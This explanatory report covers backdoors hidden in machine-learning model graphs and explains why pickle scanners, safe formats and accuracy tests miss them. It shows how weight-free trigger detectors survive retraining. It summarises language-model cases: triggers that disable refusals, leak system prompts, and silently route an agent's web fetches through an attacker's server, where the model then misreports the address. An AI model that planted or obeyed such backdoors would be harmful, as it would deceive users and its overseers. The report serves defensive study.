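# Detecting tampered models: why backdoors in model graphs escape scanners, signatures and tests

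## What is in a shared model file, and where can a backdoor sit?

A machine learning model is a file, or a small bundle of files, that people copy and reuse much like software. Training a good one takes a lot of computing, so most developers download a model that somebody else has trained, usually from a public hub. Hugging Face, the largest hub, held over 2.1 million models when Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues surveyed the field in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025).

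A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that an attacker can switch on with a chosen input pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so the person who downloads it may never notice. Most research on backdoors has looked for them in the numbers a model learns during training. Newer work examines the computational graph, the network of operations that turns an input into an output. An attacker who can edit the graph can add a branch that stays idle until the trigger appears and then overrides the model's output. The usual checks on model files are mostly designed to detect other dangers.

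### Weights and graph

The security company HiddenLayer demonstrated graph backdoors using ResNet, a common family of image classifiers. The model takes a photograph scaled to 224 by 224 pixels and returns 1,000 scores, one per category. The category with the highest score is the model's answer.

In between lie many layers. In the textbook form, layer i computes

aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where aᵢ₋₁ is the list of numbers arriving from the layer before, and φ is a fixed function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the values of wᵢ and bᵢ, and these are the weights. Everything else in the line belongs to the graph: the multiplication, the addition, the function φ, and the connection that carries the result to the next layer. Each elementary operation is an operator.

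In ResNet's graph, some connections skip layers and rejoin the main path by addition. A side branch is therefore not unusual in itself.

### From training code to chip

The classifier starts as Python source code that describes its layers and how they connect. When the code runs, it fills the weights with random numbers, which training then adjusts. The program also builds the graph each time it runs, so no file holds one yet.

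PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models, can save a trained model in two ways. The first saves only the weights, so whoever loads the file must supply matching architecture code. The second saves the whole model object, although loading a custom model still requires its class definition. PyTorch writes both with pickle, Python's built-in tool for turning objects into bytes. Many publishers now use safetensors instead, a Hugging Face format that stores weights but no graph. *CryptoTensors* (2025) notes that many state-of-the-art models come in this format by default.

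To run the classifier outside Python, the developer exports it to ONNX, an open format that many programs can read. The exporter drops the Python classes and writes a graph and its weights, so the graph is now an explicit part of the file. TensorFlow, CoreML and OpenVINO also have formats that store a graph.

In the last step, a compiler reworks the model's ONNX graph for a particular processor. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, describes ONNX as an intermediate representation, a stage between the developer's code and the final machine instructions. The compiler's output still contains the weights, but its operations may no longer match those in the ONNX graph one for one.

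| File | Weights | Graph | Can loading it run code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python source | No | As program text | It is code |
| PyTorch, whole model (pickle) | Yes | Inside a Python object | Yes, by design |
| PyTorch, weights only (pickle) | Yes | No | Only functions that a restricted loader allows |
| Safetensors | Yes | No | No |
| ONNX | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Chip-specific format | Yes | Reworked for the chip | Depends on the format; it may contain machine code |

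Downloads are often bundles of these, along with settings files. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers now download for a model that handles both images and text: weights, architecture definitions, encoders, tokenizers (which cut text into units) and exported graphs. Several of those parts determine what the model computes.

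### What "safe" promises

A pickle file is in effect a small program. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that Python rebuilds the saved object by executing instructions from the file, some of which import a Python function by name and call it. Whoever wrote the file can therefore choose what code runs on any machine that loads it, before the model is used. Python's documentation warns that the `pickle` module "is not secure".

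Since version 2.6, PyTorch has used a restricted loader by default, which permits only a short list of functions. But when Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, they found that 15.4 per cent contained at least one model the restricted loader would refuse. Pickle was still common in March 2025, when it appeared in about 44.9 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads.

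Safetensors files contain no instructions. According to Docs.rs, each file begins with eight bytes giving the length of a header. The header lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the raw numbers follow. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page says that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code. However, when the security firm Trail of Bits (2023) reviewed safetensors, it found that the utility for converting PyTorch files was vulnerable to arbitrary code execution.

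Safetensors' safety guarantee covers only the act of loading, so a model with a backdoor in its weights will still load normally. The guarantee also excludes the architecture code, which must come from outside the safetensors file. Digregorio and colleagues observe that weights-only formats "merely shift the trust problem" to that code. Since a safetensors file cannot hold a graph backdoor, an attacker could put one in the accompanying Python file instead.

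ONNX is called safe for a different reason: its graphs use a limited set of predefined operators. Digregorio and colleagues judge that this makes arbitrary code execution unlikely, although external libraries can extend the set. They also note that ONNX's documentation makes no explicit security claim. However, scikit-learn, another Python library, calls ONNX the "most secure solution" for storing its models.

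Other researchers are more cautious about ONNX. Kellas and colleagues class it among formats with operations that an attacker could abuse in specific settings, though they know of no real attack. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) goes further and lists ONNX with pickle as vulnerable to code injection on loading. That is hard to reconcile with how ONNX works, since it stores the model as data and preserves no Python objects. The format-by-format comparison by Digregorio and colleagues seems more reliable.

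A model stored as data can also be unsafe to load. TensorFlow's SavedModel format holds a graph and weights, and *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) rates it inherently more secure than pickle, but TensorFlow's developers describe it as insecure for untrusted models. Digregorio and colleagues also found six previously unknown ways to run code through Keras and Skops, two tools that rely on plain-text descriptions of the model for security.

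These disputes are all about foreign code, which a graph backdoor doesn't need. It can consist of comparisons, multiplications and additions, operators that any legitimate model might use, so an ONNX file can be "safe" in the strictest sense anyone uses and still contain a backdoor.

### Three ways in

*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) defines a backdoor as hidden, unauthorised functionality that an attacker can activate with a trigger, which the paper treats as a modification of the input. For an ordinary input x, a classifier f returns f(x) = y. Adding the trigger τ changes the output to f(x ⊕ τ) = ŷ, where the attacker chooses ŷ. Childress and colleagues distinguish three places where a backdoor can enter: the training data, the weights and the graph.

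The first backdoors were planted through training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) added images with a small bright mark in one corner to the training set of a standard network for reading handwritten digits, and gave those images false labels. In one version, they labelled every marked digit as the next digit up. The trained network misread over 99 per cent of marked digits as planned. Its error on unmarked digits was 0.48 per cent, against 0.50 per cent for a network trained without the marked images, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor.

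They repeated the attack on a detector of American street signs, using triggers the size of a sticky note, and the detector classified over 90 per cent of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1 and 90.2 per cent, depending on the trigger, close to the untampered detector's 90.0 per cent. But with one trigger, a picture of a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent, and a user who checked each class separately might have questioned the drop.

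An attacker can also alter the weights of a finished model directly, or fine-tune it (train it further) towards a malicious goal. Like data poisoning, both methods produce a weight backdoor, which sits in the model's weights and leaves the graph as the user expects it.

Gu and colleagues also considered putting the backdoor in the graph. They sketched a design in which a second network detects the trigger and a final layer then substitutes the attacker's answer. They set it aside because in their scenario the user specified the architecture and the attacker could return only weights. They used poisoning to produce the same behaviour without changing the graph.

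That restriction no longer fits how people obtain models, since a download often includes the architecture. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) dropped the restriction and built a backdoor into the architecture itself that still worked after they retrained every weight from scratch.

### Who could plant one, and what the downloader sees

The attacker has to alter the model before the victim loads it, but needs little else. Briglia and colleagues assume the attacker has no access to the victim's data, computers or prompts.

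The publisher of a model is the most obvious person to suspect of planting a backdoor in it. In an example from Langford and colleagues, a driver often uses a private road with a camera that reads licence plates. The driver uploads a plate-reading model that reports a wrong number whenever a certain sticker is beside the plate. The road's operator downloads the model and fine-tunes it on local images.

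Someone other than the publisher may also tamper with a model. They can re-upload a well-known model with an altered graph, or replace the original. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the risks of the open-model ecosystem. Gu and colleagues looked into how easily a swap might go unnoticed on the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular source of image models. For one model, the published hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, did not match the file on offer. None of the 24 comments on the page mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected a forgotten update rather than an attack, but the lack of comments about it suggests that few people were checking.

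An attacker could also compromise an export tool or compiler. The publisher is then a victim too, because the source code is clean and the branch appears only in the output. Childress and colleagues add tampering with automated architecture search, software that designs a graph by trial and error.

The person downloading a model sees its files, the name of the account that uploaded them, any documentation, and scan results if the hub scans uploads. They can run the model on their own test images and, if the file stores a graph, view it in a tool such as Netron. They do not see the training data or the export process, and they do not know the trigger for any backdoor.

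People checking a shared model often lack a reference graph, a trusted copy of the graph the model is supposed to have. Without one, an unfamiliar operator is weak evidence of tampering, because honest versions of the same model differ. Langford and colleagues note that the ResNet18 on PyTorch's hub differs from the original design in some of its convolutions, and also differs from a popular community version.

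### Measuring attacks and detectors

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. If a classifier gets 930 of 1,000 ordinary photographs right, its clean accuracy is 93 per cent. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Suppose the attacker wants the model to label every triggered photograph "goldfish", and adds the trigger to 200 photographs of other things. If the model labels 190 of them "goldfish", the attack success rate is 95 per cent.

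Some attacks aim only to make the model give wrong answers, without targeting a particular one. Researchers measure these attacks by the model's accuracy on triggered inputs, where a lower score means a more successful attack. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Their ordinary model scored 81.4 per cent on clean images and 77.8 per cent with the trigger added. The model with the graph backdoor scored 80.2 per cent on clean images, so a user who saw only that score would have had little reason to suspect it. With the trigger added, it scored 10.0 per cent, which is what guessing would give. They trained 50 models and picked the best for the attacker, so the figures show what an attacker willing to train many models could publish rather than a typical result.

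A detector's false alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags, so a detector that flags 10 of 500 clean models has a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. If nearly all of Hugging Face's 2.1 million models are clean, running that detector on the whole hub would flag about 42,000 clean models, and somebody would have to separate them from the few flagged models that had been tampered with.

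## How does a graph backdoor work, and why does retraining leave it in place?

A graph backdoor has three parts. The trigger detector outputs 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. A signal path carries that number to a later point in the graph, where the override uses it to choose between the model's own answer and the attacker's.

For a classifier, one formula covers all three:

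output = (1 − d(x))·f(x) + d(x)·t

Here x is the input, f(x) is the list of scores the untampered classifier would give, d(x) is the detector's number, and t is a fixed list of scores chosen by the attacker. Langford and colleagues use a shorter version, f(x)·(1 − d(x)), which is the same formula with t set to zero, so their model returns all zeros when triggered.

Suppose a classifier knows three categories, cat, dog and goldfish, and gives a photograph of a dog the scores (1, 6, 2). The attacker wants "goldfish" and sets t to (0, 0, 10). Without the trigger, d(x) is 0:

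(1 − 0)·(1, 6, 2) + 0·(0, 0, 10) = (1, 6, 2)

The highest score is still the one for dog. With the trigger in the picture, d(x) is 1:

(1 − 1)·(1, 6, 2) + 1·(0, 0, 10) = (0, 0, 10)

The output is now "goldfish", and it would be the same for any photograph, because multiplying by zero erases the model's original result.

The first calculation shows why clean accuracy cannot reveal the backdoor. If d(x) is exactly 0 for every test photograph, the tampered model's output is exactly f(x), so the two models make the same errors, however large the test set is. The only difference is the time that the extra operators take.

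This assumes that the detector gives exactly 0 when the trigger is absent. If it leaks, and gives 0.1 for an ordinary photograph of a dog, the scores become (0.9, 5.4, 2.8). The answer is still dog, but by a smaller margin. In this example, a leak above about 0.29 would change the answer to goldfish even without the trigger. The first published graph backdoor did leak, and it lost some accuracy as a result.

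### What training can and cannot change

Training shows the model labelled examples, measures its error and adjusts each weight in the direction that would reduce the error. The size of the adjustment depends on the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when the weight changes slightly. For a weight w inside f, the formula gives

∂output/∂w = (1 − d(x)) · ∂f(x)/∂w

Neither the detector nor the attacker's scores contain weights that training can adjust, so they contribute no gradients of their own. On a clean example, d(x) is 0 and the gradient is the same as in an untampered model, so training proceeds as usual. On a triggered example, d(x) is 1 and the gradient is zero.

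Suppose the user's training set happened to include photographs with the trigger, all correctly labeled. The model would misclassify them and the measured error would be large, but that error would not change any weight. Langford and colleagues write that the network does not learn from data that contains the trigger.

Starting again from random weights doesn't remove the backdoor either. It replaces f with some new function g, and the output becomes (1 − d(x))·g(x) + d(x)·t. When d(x) is 1, the output is still t.

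A weight backdoor lacks this protection. The model responds to the trigger using the same weights it uses for ordinary inputs, so further training may overwrite the backdoor. Discarding the weights removes it.

A graph backdoor is guaranteed to survive retraining only if the user keeps the graph. Copying only the weights into architecture code from a trusted source drops the branch that the attacker added.

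The detector must also read values whose meaning does not change with retraining. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that detectors consistently failed when they did not read the input image directly. After a few layers, the image is a set of intermediate numbers whose meaning depends on the weights, so an attacker who doesn't know the future weights cannot know what the trigger will look like there. Even retraining on the same data can make filters swap places. Langford and colleagues therefore look for places where the numbers keep a known meaning whatever the weights are, mainly the raw input, the final output and the output of any part of the model that the user keeps frozen.

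Finally, the formula puts the override at the very end. If the override acts earlier, retraining could adjust the weights in later layers to cancel its signal, but only if the detector fires during training. A detector that often fires by accident would provide plenty of examples for this.

### The first design, and its faults

Other researchers had already added malicious parts to finished models. According to Childress and colleagues, Qi and colleagues inserted a tiny sub-network into a model at deployment and got it to respond to every triggered input. Bober-Irizar and colleagues asked whether a backdoor could also survive if an honest user retrained the model from scratch. They posted their paper in June 2022 and presented it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2023.

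The trigger was a three-by-three-pixel checkerboard in the bottom left corner of an image. An extra connection ran from the raw image to a layer near the end of the network. A detector on that connection produced a large number for a checkerboard and a small one otherwise, and the network added this number to its internal values. An earlier version looked for a small white block, but ordinary white areas could set it off. Checkerboards are rarer in natural images, so the second version reduced accuracy on clean images less and did more damage when triggered.

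This design adds to the model's internal values instead of replacing its answer, so it only approximates the formula. The attack is therefore untargeted, meaning the attacker could ruin the answer but could not choose what the model output instead.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared the graph backdoor with two weight backdoors, one made by poisoning the training data, as in *BadNets*, and the other by editing the weights by hand. The graph backdoor had no advantage when the user ran the model exactly as supplied. On CIFAR-10, the trigger reduced the poisoned model's accuracy by almost exactly as much as it did the graph-backdoored model's, and the poisoned model scored one point higher on clean images.

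The difference appeared once the user trained the model further. In one test, the attacker supplied a classifier for German traffic signs, and the user fine-tuned it on a much smaller set of Belgian signs. The hand-edited backdoor was gone after one epoch, a single pass through the training data. The poisoned one faded more slowly. The graph backdoor kept working, although the wrong answer it produced sometimes changed as the weights did.

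In a harsher test, the user discarded every weight and trained the network on a new task, recognising celebrities' faces. Neither weight backdoor had any effect afterwards, but the graph backdoor cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of guessing. In the published examples, the retrained model identified every triggered face as Will Smith. Nobody had chosen him as the target, and another training run might have produced a different name.

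The backdoor also worsened results on clean images. For one example face, the score for the right person was 91 per cent in a clean model and 37 per cent in the backdoored one. Some versions of the backdoor did not survive training, because the other weights adjusted to counteract them. When the team searched for backdoored designs with automated architecture search, the effects were too small to matter and disappeared within a few epochs of training. Being part of the architecture is therefore not enough for a backdoor to persist, as it also needs a detector that works without weights.

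The team built one targeted version, which assigned 100 per cent of triggered images to a chosen category after retraining from scratch. They left it as a side experiment because it needed an odd-looking output layer that a person could easily notice.

### Twelve types

Langford and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the 2022 backdoor, set out to remove its faults. They write that it worked only some of the time, training could disable it, it recognised only one kind of pattern, and it used operations that ONNX did not support.

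Their main advance was a general trigger detector built from elementary logic operations, which they expressed with standard operators that have no weights. These operations can be combined into any yes-or-no test, so the attacker can in principle choose any pattern as the trigger. Because nothing in the detector is learned, it gives the same answer before and after training.

They then sorted graph backdoors along three dimensions:

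- **Detection.** The detector either has the trigger pattern stored in the graph as constants or works entirely through operators, with no stored pattern.
- **Path.** The signal can travel on a separate connection. It can also share the model's own layers, or it can leave and rejoin them several times, which the paper calls interleaved.
- **Goal.** The attack is either targeted or untargeted.

Two kinds of detection, three paths and two goals combine to give twelve types of backdoor. A separate path is the simplest, because nothing else in the network touches the signal. On a shared path, the signal passes through layers meant for ordinary data, so a targeted attack must make it resemble data from the target category, which gets harder as the dataset gets more complex. An interleaved backdoor needs several partial detectors working together. Langford and colleagues consider it hard to build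 and potentially very hard to detect.

They built all twelve and trained them on CIFAR-10, mostly using ResNet18. Every one had a 100 per cent attack success rate and no measurable loss of clean accuracy. The backdoors differed mainly in how much they slowed the model down.

| Path | Goal | Added running time, operator-based | Added running time, constant-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Targeted | 6.0% | 4.6% |
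| Separate | Untargeted | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| Shared | Targeted | 11,380% | 4.5% |
| Shared | Untargeted | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| Interleaved | Targeted | 7.7% | 6.2% |
| Interleaved | Untargeted | 8.0% | 6.4% |

The paper gives the median slowdown as 5.4 per cent, although the twelve values in its table give 5.7. A user would need a clean copy of the model to notice a delay that small. The exception is the operator-based, shared-path, targeted type, which made the model over a hundred times slower and used a great deal of memory, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would not choose it. Ten of the twelve types needed at most 22 extra lines of code, and participants in the paper's user study usually missed the backdoors they were shown.

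In the strongest result, Langford and colleagues trained clean and backdoored models side by side and got identical weights, bit for bit, so comparing only the weights would not reveal the backdoor. Training normally involves chance, in the random starting weights and the order of the examples. They fixed the random seed, so that every run made the same random choices, and switched off the remaining sources of variation. Identical weights are what the gradient formula predicts if the detector gives exactly 0 on all the training data, because each adjustment is then the same in both models.

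When the detector leaked, averaging 0.1 on clean images, training produced different weights from the clean model's, although accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points. The paper also tests leaks in backdoors added after training. A clean ResNet18 scored 92.96 per cent on CIFAR-10. With an average leak of 0.1, one targeted shared-path backdoor reduced that to 90.76 per cent, while an untargeted separate-path backdoor left it unchanged. With a leak of 0.001, no version lost any accuracy.

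These experiments all used one small dataset and, to stay comparable with the earlier work, the same checkerboard trigger. The claim that any pattern can work as a trigger therefore rests on the logic of the construction, which seems sound, and not on the measured success rates.

According to Childress and colleagues, Langford and colleagues also ran an experiment on ImageNet, a much bigger image collection. The graph backdoor reportedly kept a 96.2 per cent success rate after full retraining from random weights, while a *BadNets* backdoor fell below 2 per cent. The February 2024 preprint by Langford and colleagues contains neither the figure nor any ImageNet retraining. A later version appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, so the figure may have another source, but the preprint's tables are safer evidence.

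### Fine-tuning a graph backdoor and a weight backdoor

Langford and colleagues mostly considered users who train a model themselves. HiddenLayer studied finished models and used the name ShadowLogic for the backdoors it added to their graphs. In its first demonstration, a ResNet classifier labelled 11 photographs normally, but labelled each of them "tench", a type of fish, when it had a patch of red pixels.

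Another version used the model's own output as its trigger, so the image needed no mark. When the model answered "German shepherd", the backdoor changed the answer to "Pomeranian". In a third version, a system that finds objects in video stopped reporting a person whenever a cup was also in view.

HiddenLayer claimed in its announcement that these backdoors persist through fine-tuning, but reported no test. It published a test in August 2025. *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025) describes a hypothetical security camera that decides whether a person is present. The model was a small network with three convolutional layers and two further layers, trained on the public Visual Wake Words dataset. The trigger was a red square in the top left corner of the image, intended to make the camera miss the person.

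The researchers made two tampered copies of the model. For the graph backdoor, they had ChatGPT add extra logic to the model's code. For the weight backdoor, they fine-tuned the original model on data in which 30 per cent of the "person" images had a red square and the label "not person". Then, acting as the victim, they briefly fine-tuned both copies on clean data.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Trigger success |
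|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| Graph backdoor | 76.77% | 100% |
| Graph backdoor, after clean fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| Weight backdoor | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Weight backdoor, after clean fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

The original model has a "success" rate of 36.16 per cent even though nobody had tampered with it. Presumably it misses the person in about a third of these images whether or not the red square is there. The rate for the weight backdoor after fine-tuning, in the last row, is slightly lower at 35.68 per cent, so by this measure there was nothing left to remove. Ring and Divyanshu instead write that fine-tuning more than halved the backdoor's effect and that longer training would weaken it further.

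The graph backdoor behaved as the formula predicts. Tampering left clean accuracy unchanged to two decimal places. Fine-tuning raised it slightly, but the trigger still worked every time. The backdoor also survived conversion to ONNX and then to TensorRT, Nvidia's format for running models on its chips.

HiddenLayer sells a scanner for such backdoors, and the article ends by recommending it, which is a reason to read its results with care. This matters little for the graph backdoor, because the mathematics leads to the same result as the experiment. The evidence on the weight backdoor is less secure, because the model was tiny, the fine-tuning was short, and the backdoor worked poorly. It lowered clean accuracy by over nine points and failed on about a quarter of triggered images, while the *BadNets* attack on handwritten digits had neither problem.

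Better backdoors in the weights can last longer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) tested one that alters only a classifier's fully connected layers, and fine-tuned those layers for 20 epochs on a small set of clean images. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed above 99 per cent in two kinds of network but fell from 93.5 to 40.3 per cent in ResNet-18. On German traffic signs, it fell from 75.0 to 4.9 per cent in one of those two networks. Accuracy on clean images recovered quickly regardless, so a user might have concluded that the fine-tuning had repaired the model.

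Other kinds of model show similar results. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) trained a language model to reveal its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, when the input reached a certain length. After fine-tuning on the unrelated task of sorting news articles, the model still did so about 40 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55 per cent, compared with 91.68 per cent for a clean model with the same fine-tuning.

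*Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) studied models that control robots, and aimed the backdoor at the parts that fine-tuning changes least. The backdoor kept average success rates of 95.3 and 91.7 per cent in two simulators and 79.8 per cent on real robots, compared with 31.7 to 39.4 per cent for an earlier method in the same settings.

Fine-tuning therefore does not always remove a weight backdoor. Whether the backdoor survives depends on the model, the data and how the attacker planted it, and a user who doesn't know it is there cannot tell how much remains. Retraining from random weights does remove it, but few people who download a large model could afford to do this. Neither kind of training removes a graph backdoor that has a sound detector.

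### Language models and tools

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an attacker has no single list of scores to replace. HiddenLayer first showed that a graph backdoor could still control the output. In its demonstration, Microsoft's small Phi-3 model produced a fixed sentence chosen by the attacker when a prompt contained a certain word.

In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) targeted the model's safety training instead. They altered Phi-3 and Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, so that a trigger phrase at the start of a prompt switched off refusals. When tested on harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, the original models complied with none. With the trigger, the altered Phi-3 complied with 62 per cent and the altered Llama with 70 per cent. The change added roughly 5 milliseconds to a 400-millisecond response,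 or about 1.2 per cent, and ordinary answers looked the same as before.

Those rates are well below the 100 per cent that image classifiers reached. One likely reason is that this override changes how the model responds without supplying a fixed answer, so the model's own weights still have to generate the text. This also weakens the argument about retraining. Fine-tuning cannot stop a weight-free detector from recognising its phrase, but it could change what the model does next. Schulz and colleagues say they did not test this. They think it plausible that the backdoor would persist and point to the camera experiment, although the override there did supply a fixed answer.

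More recent work has turned to models that use tools, for instance to fetch web pages or query databases. In *Agentic ShadowLogic*, Divyanshu (2026) altered Phi-4, a later Microsoft model. Whenever the model fetched a page, its request passed through a server the attacker controlled. The server recorded the request and forwarded it, the page came back as expected, and the model's reply named the original address. Such an attacker could collect any passwords or access keys in the traffic, or alter the page before the model read it.

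In a second demonstration, the user asked the model which address it had fetched. The attacker's server had added a hidden instruction to the page, and the model followed it and gave the original address.

In both cases, the backdoor responded to something the model does in normal use, so the user typed no secret phrase and the attacker never had to send an input. This also makes the trigger much more common than a checkerboard or a red square, so anyone who logged the model's outgoing requests would see the unfamiliar address on the first fetch. Divyanshu notes that users don't usually see those requests. The article gives no success rate and reports no fine-tuning tests, so its claim that the backdoor persists rests on the earlier experiments.

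A graph backdoor can harm people other than the user whose input triggers it. Childress and colleagues cite a design that leaks or alters the results of other users whose requests the model processes in the same batch.

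## What do model file scanners look for?

Hugging Face scans every file in its repositories for malware each time somebody adds or changes one, according to its *Malware Scanning*. The scan includes ClamAV, an ordinary antivirus program that does not cover attacks through pickle. Other tools, made for model files, cover those attacks. Nearly all of them look for foreign code, meaning instructions that would make the user's machine do something other than load and run the model.

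### Reading a pickle without running it

Most instructions in a pickle file do harmless work, such as storing a piece of text or adding a number to a list. The danger comes from those that import and call functions. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle cannot contain a function of its own and can only refer to one by name. An attacker who wants the file to do harm therefore has to name something, and a scanner can look for the name:

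1. The scanner finds the pickle data. A PyTorch file, for example, is usually a zip archive with a pickle inside.
2. It decodes the instructions one by one without executing them.
3. It lists every function and class that the file would import.
4. It compares this list with a blocklist of dangerous names, an allowlist of harmless ones, or both.
5. It reports any name that is on the blocklist or missing from the allowlist.

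Hugging Face checks pickle files with PickleScan, an open-source scanner. Its project page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, shows an example of a model file that imports `eval`, a built-in function that runs text as Python code. An image classifier has no obvious need for `eval`, so importing it is good evidence that something is wrong.

A blocklist works only if it is complete. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that this is impossible because the list would have to cover practically every Python library. The company's own scanner, Fickling, instead uses an allowlist of imports that cannot run code, read or change parts of other objects, import anything further, or load another pickle. Trail of Bits chose these imports after inspecting 3,000 pickle files from Hugging Face's most popular repositories. An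 allowlist also flags harmless models that use unusual imports.

Neither kind of list accounts for how a file uses a function. JFrog (2025), a security company with its own scanner, gives the example of `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name. Object-detection models in the popular YOLO family use it to fetch their own processing step, but an attacker could use it to fetch a function that runs system commands. A scanner that matches only the name `getattr` has to treat both files alike.

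### Which tool reads which file

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies ModelScan as a blocklist scanner, Fickling as an allowlist scanner and PickleScan as a mixture. ModelScan comes from the security company Protect AI, which also sells a scanner called Guardian. Hugging Face displays results from Guardian and JFrog's scanner beside its own.

| Scanner | Formats it covers |
|---|---|
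| PickleScan 1.0.4 | Pickle files, PyTorch zip archives, NumPy arrays |
| ModelScan 0.8.8 | Pickle and its variants (including PyTorch and joblib files), TensorFlow SavedModel, Keras |
| Fickling | Pickle and pickle-based files, including PyTorch |
| Guardian | Pickle, joblib, Keras, TensorFlow, ONNX, llamafile and others |
| JFrog | Pickle and its variants, Keras, TensorFlow, ONNX, GGUF, safetensors and others |

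None of the three open-source tools lists ONNX as a supported format. Commercial products cover more formats. For example, Palo Alto Networks' *Supported Model Formats* includes ONNX, safetensors and TensorRT. But such a list shows only which files a product can open, and buyers still need to know what it checks for inside each one.

An unsupported file can also look like a clean one. Protect AI's *ModelScan* documentation lists separate result codes for "no vulnerabilities found" and "no supported files". An automated pipeline that stops only when ModelScan reports a vulnerability would accept files with either result. On Hugging Face, a file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

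Pickle scanning also applies to a limited share of new models. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle files in 9.3 per cent of them. Kellas and colleagues reported 44.9 per cent for March 2025, but their figure covered popular repositories of any age. The difference between the two figures is therefore not a direct measure of decline, though it suggests that newer projects rely on pickle less.

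### Why a graph backdoor gives scanners nothing to match

Suppose an attacker takes the tampered classifier that outputs "goldfish" whenever the trigger appears, and publishes it as an ONNX file. The file has no pickle instructions, so a pickle scanner finds no imports. The model's graph contains only ordinary operators, none of which opens a file, contacts a server or starts a program.

An allowlist of standard operators would pass the tampered model, because the model uses only standard operators, such as comparison and multiplication. Adding those operators to a blocklist would flag a vast number of untampered models.

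A scanner that reads the graph can still miss a backdoor. ModelScan examines the operators in TensorFlow's SavedModel files, and Protect AI shows it flagging a model whose operators read and write files on the user's machine. A graph backdoor needs no access to anything outside the model, so a search for such operators finds nothing. Guardian and JFrog's scanner have rules aimed at graph backdoors, but those rules have to judge the structure of the graph rather than rely on a list of dangerous functions.

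If the extra branch is in the Python code that accompanies a pickle file, the scanner lists the name of the model's class, but the code that defines the class is outside the pickle file. An allowlist might flag the class as unfamiliar, but it would do the same for any untampered model with a custom architecture.

Scanners that run the model can also miss a graph backdoor if they look only for harmful requests to the operating system. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, which loads a model, gives it an artificial input and records its requests to the operating system. It compares those requests with 195 attack patterns, such as reading a password file and sending the contents over the network. A graph backdoor that swaps one list of scores for another only changes numbers in memory, so ModelShield would have nothing to report even if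 the artificial input happened to contain the trigger, which is unlikely. Ali and Case acknowledge that ModelShield can also miss harmful code that waits for a particular input.

A clean scan, like a safe file format, is therefore evidence that the file can't run someone else's code, but not that the model gives the answers its publisher intended.

### What the totals count

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) gives the largest published scanning figures. It reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, or nearly seven per affected model.

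Protect AI's total can include files that aren't malware, because the company treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent". An honest developer who packs a helper function into a model file can therefore add to the count. The total also combines every type of threat, with no separate figure for graph backdoors, although the company had rules for detecting them in ONNX and TensorFlow files by then.

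ModelShield applies a stricter definition and reports a model only when it observes a harmful action. Ali and Case ran it on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and confirmed 41 as malicious. All 41 were among the 105,000 models from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600. Protect AI had flagged roughly one model for every 27 repositories it scanned. The two studies covered different periods and counted different units, but the difference in definition probably explains most of the gap.

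Neither number measures how common graph backdoors are. The 41 malicious models were all designed to run code on the user's machine, and ModelShield could not have detected a model that merely gave wrong answers.

### How accurate are the scanners at finding code?

Most independent evidence comes from 336 pickle-based files, 252 clean and 84 malicious, that Kellas and colleagues assembled for *PickleBall*. Some of the malicious files were real finds and others were made for research. Ali and Case tested four open-source scanners on this set. Qin and colleagues built a set of 1,051 files, 959 clean and 92 malicious, which includes the same 336 files with one label corrected. The two tests are therefore not fully independent of each other, and both teams were promoting a rival tool.

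| Scanner | 336 files: malicious files missed | 336 files: clean files flagged | 1,051 files: scan completed | 1,051 files: malicious files missed | 1,051 files: clean files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 5 of 84 | 16 of 252 | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
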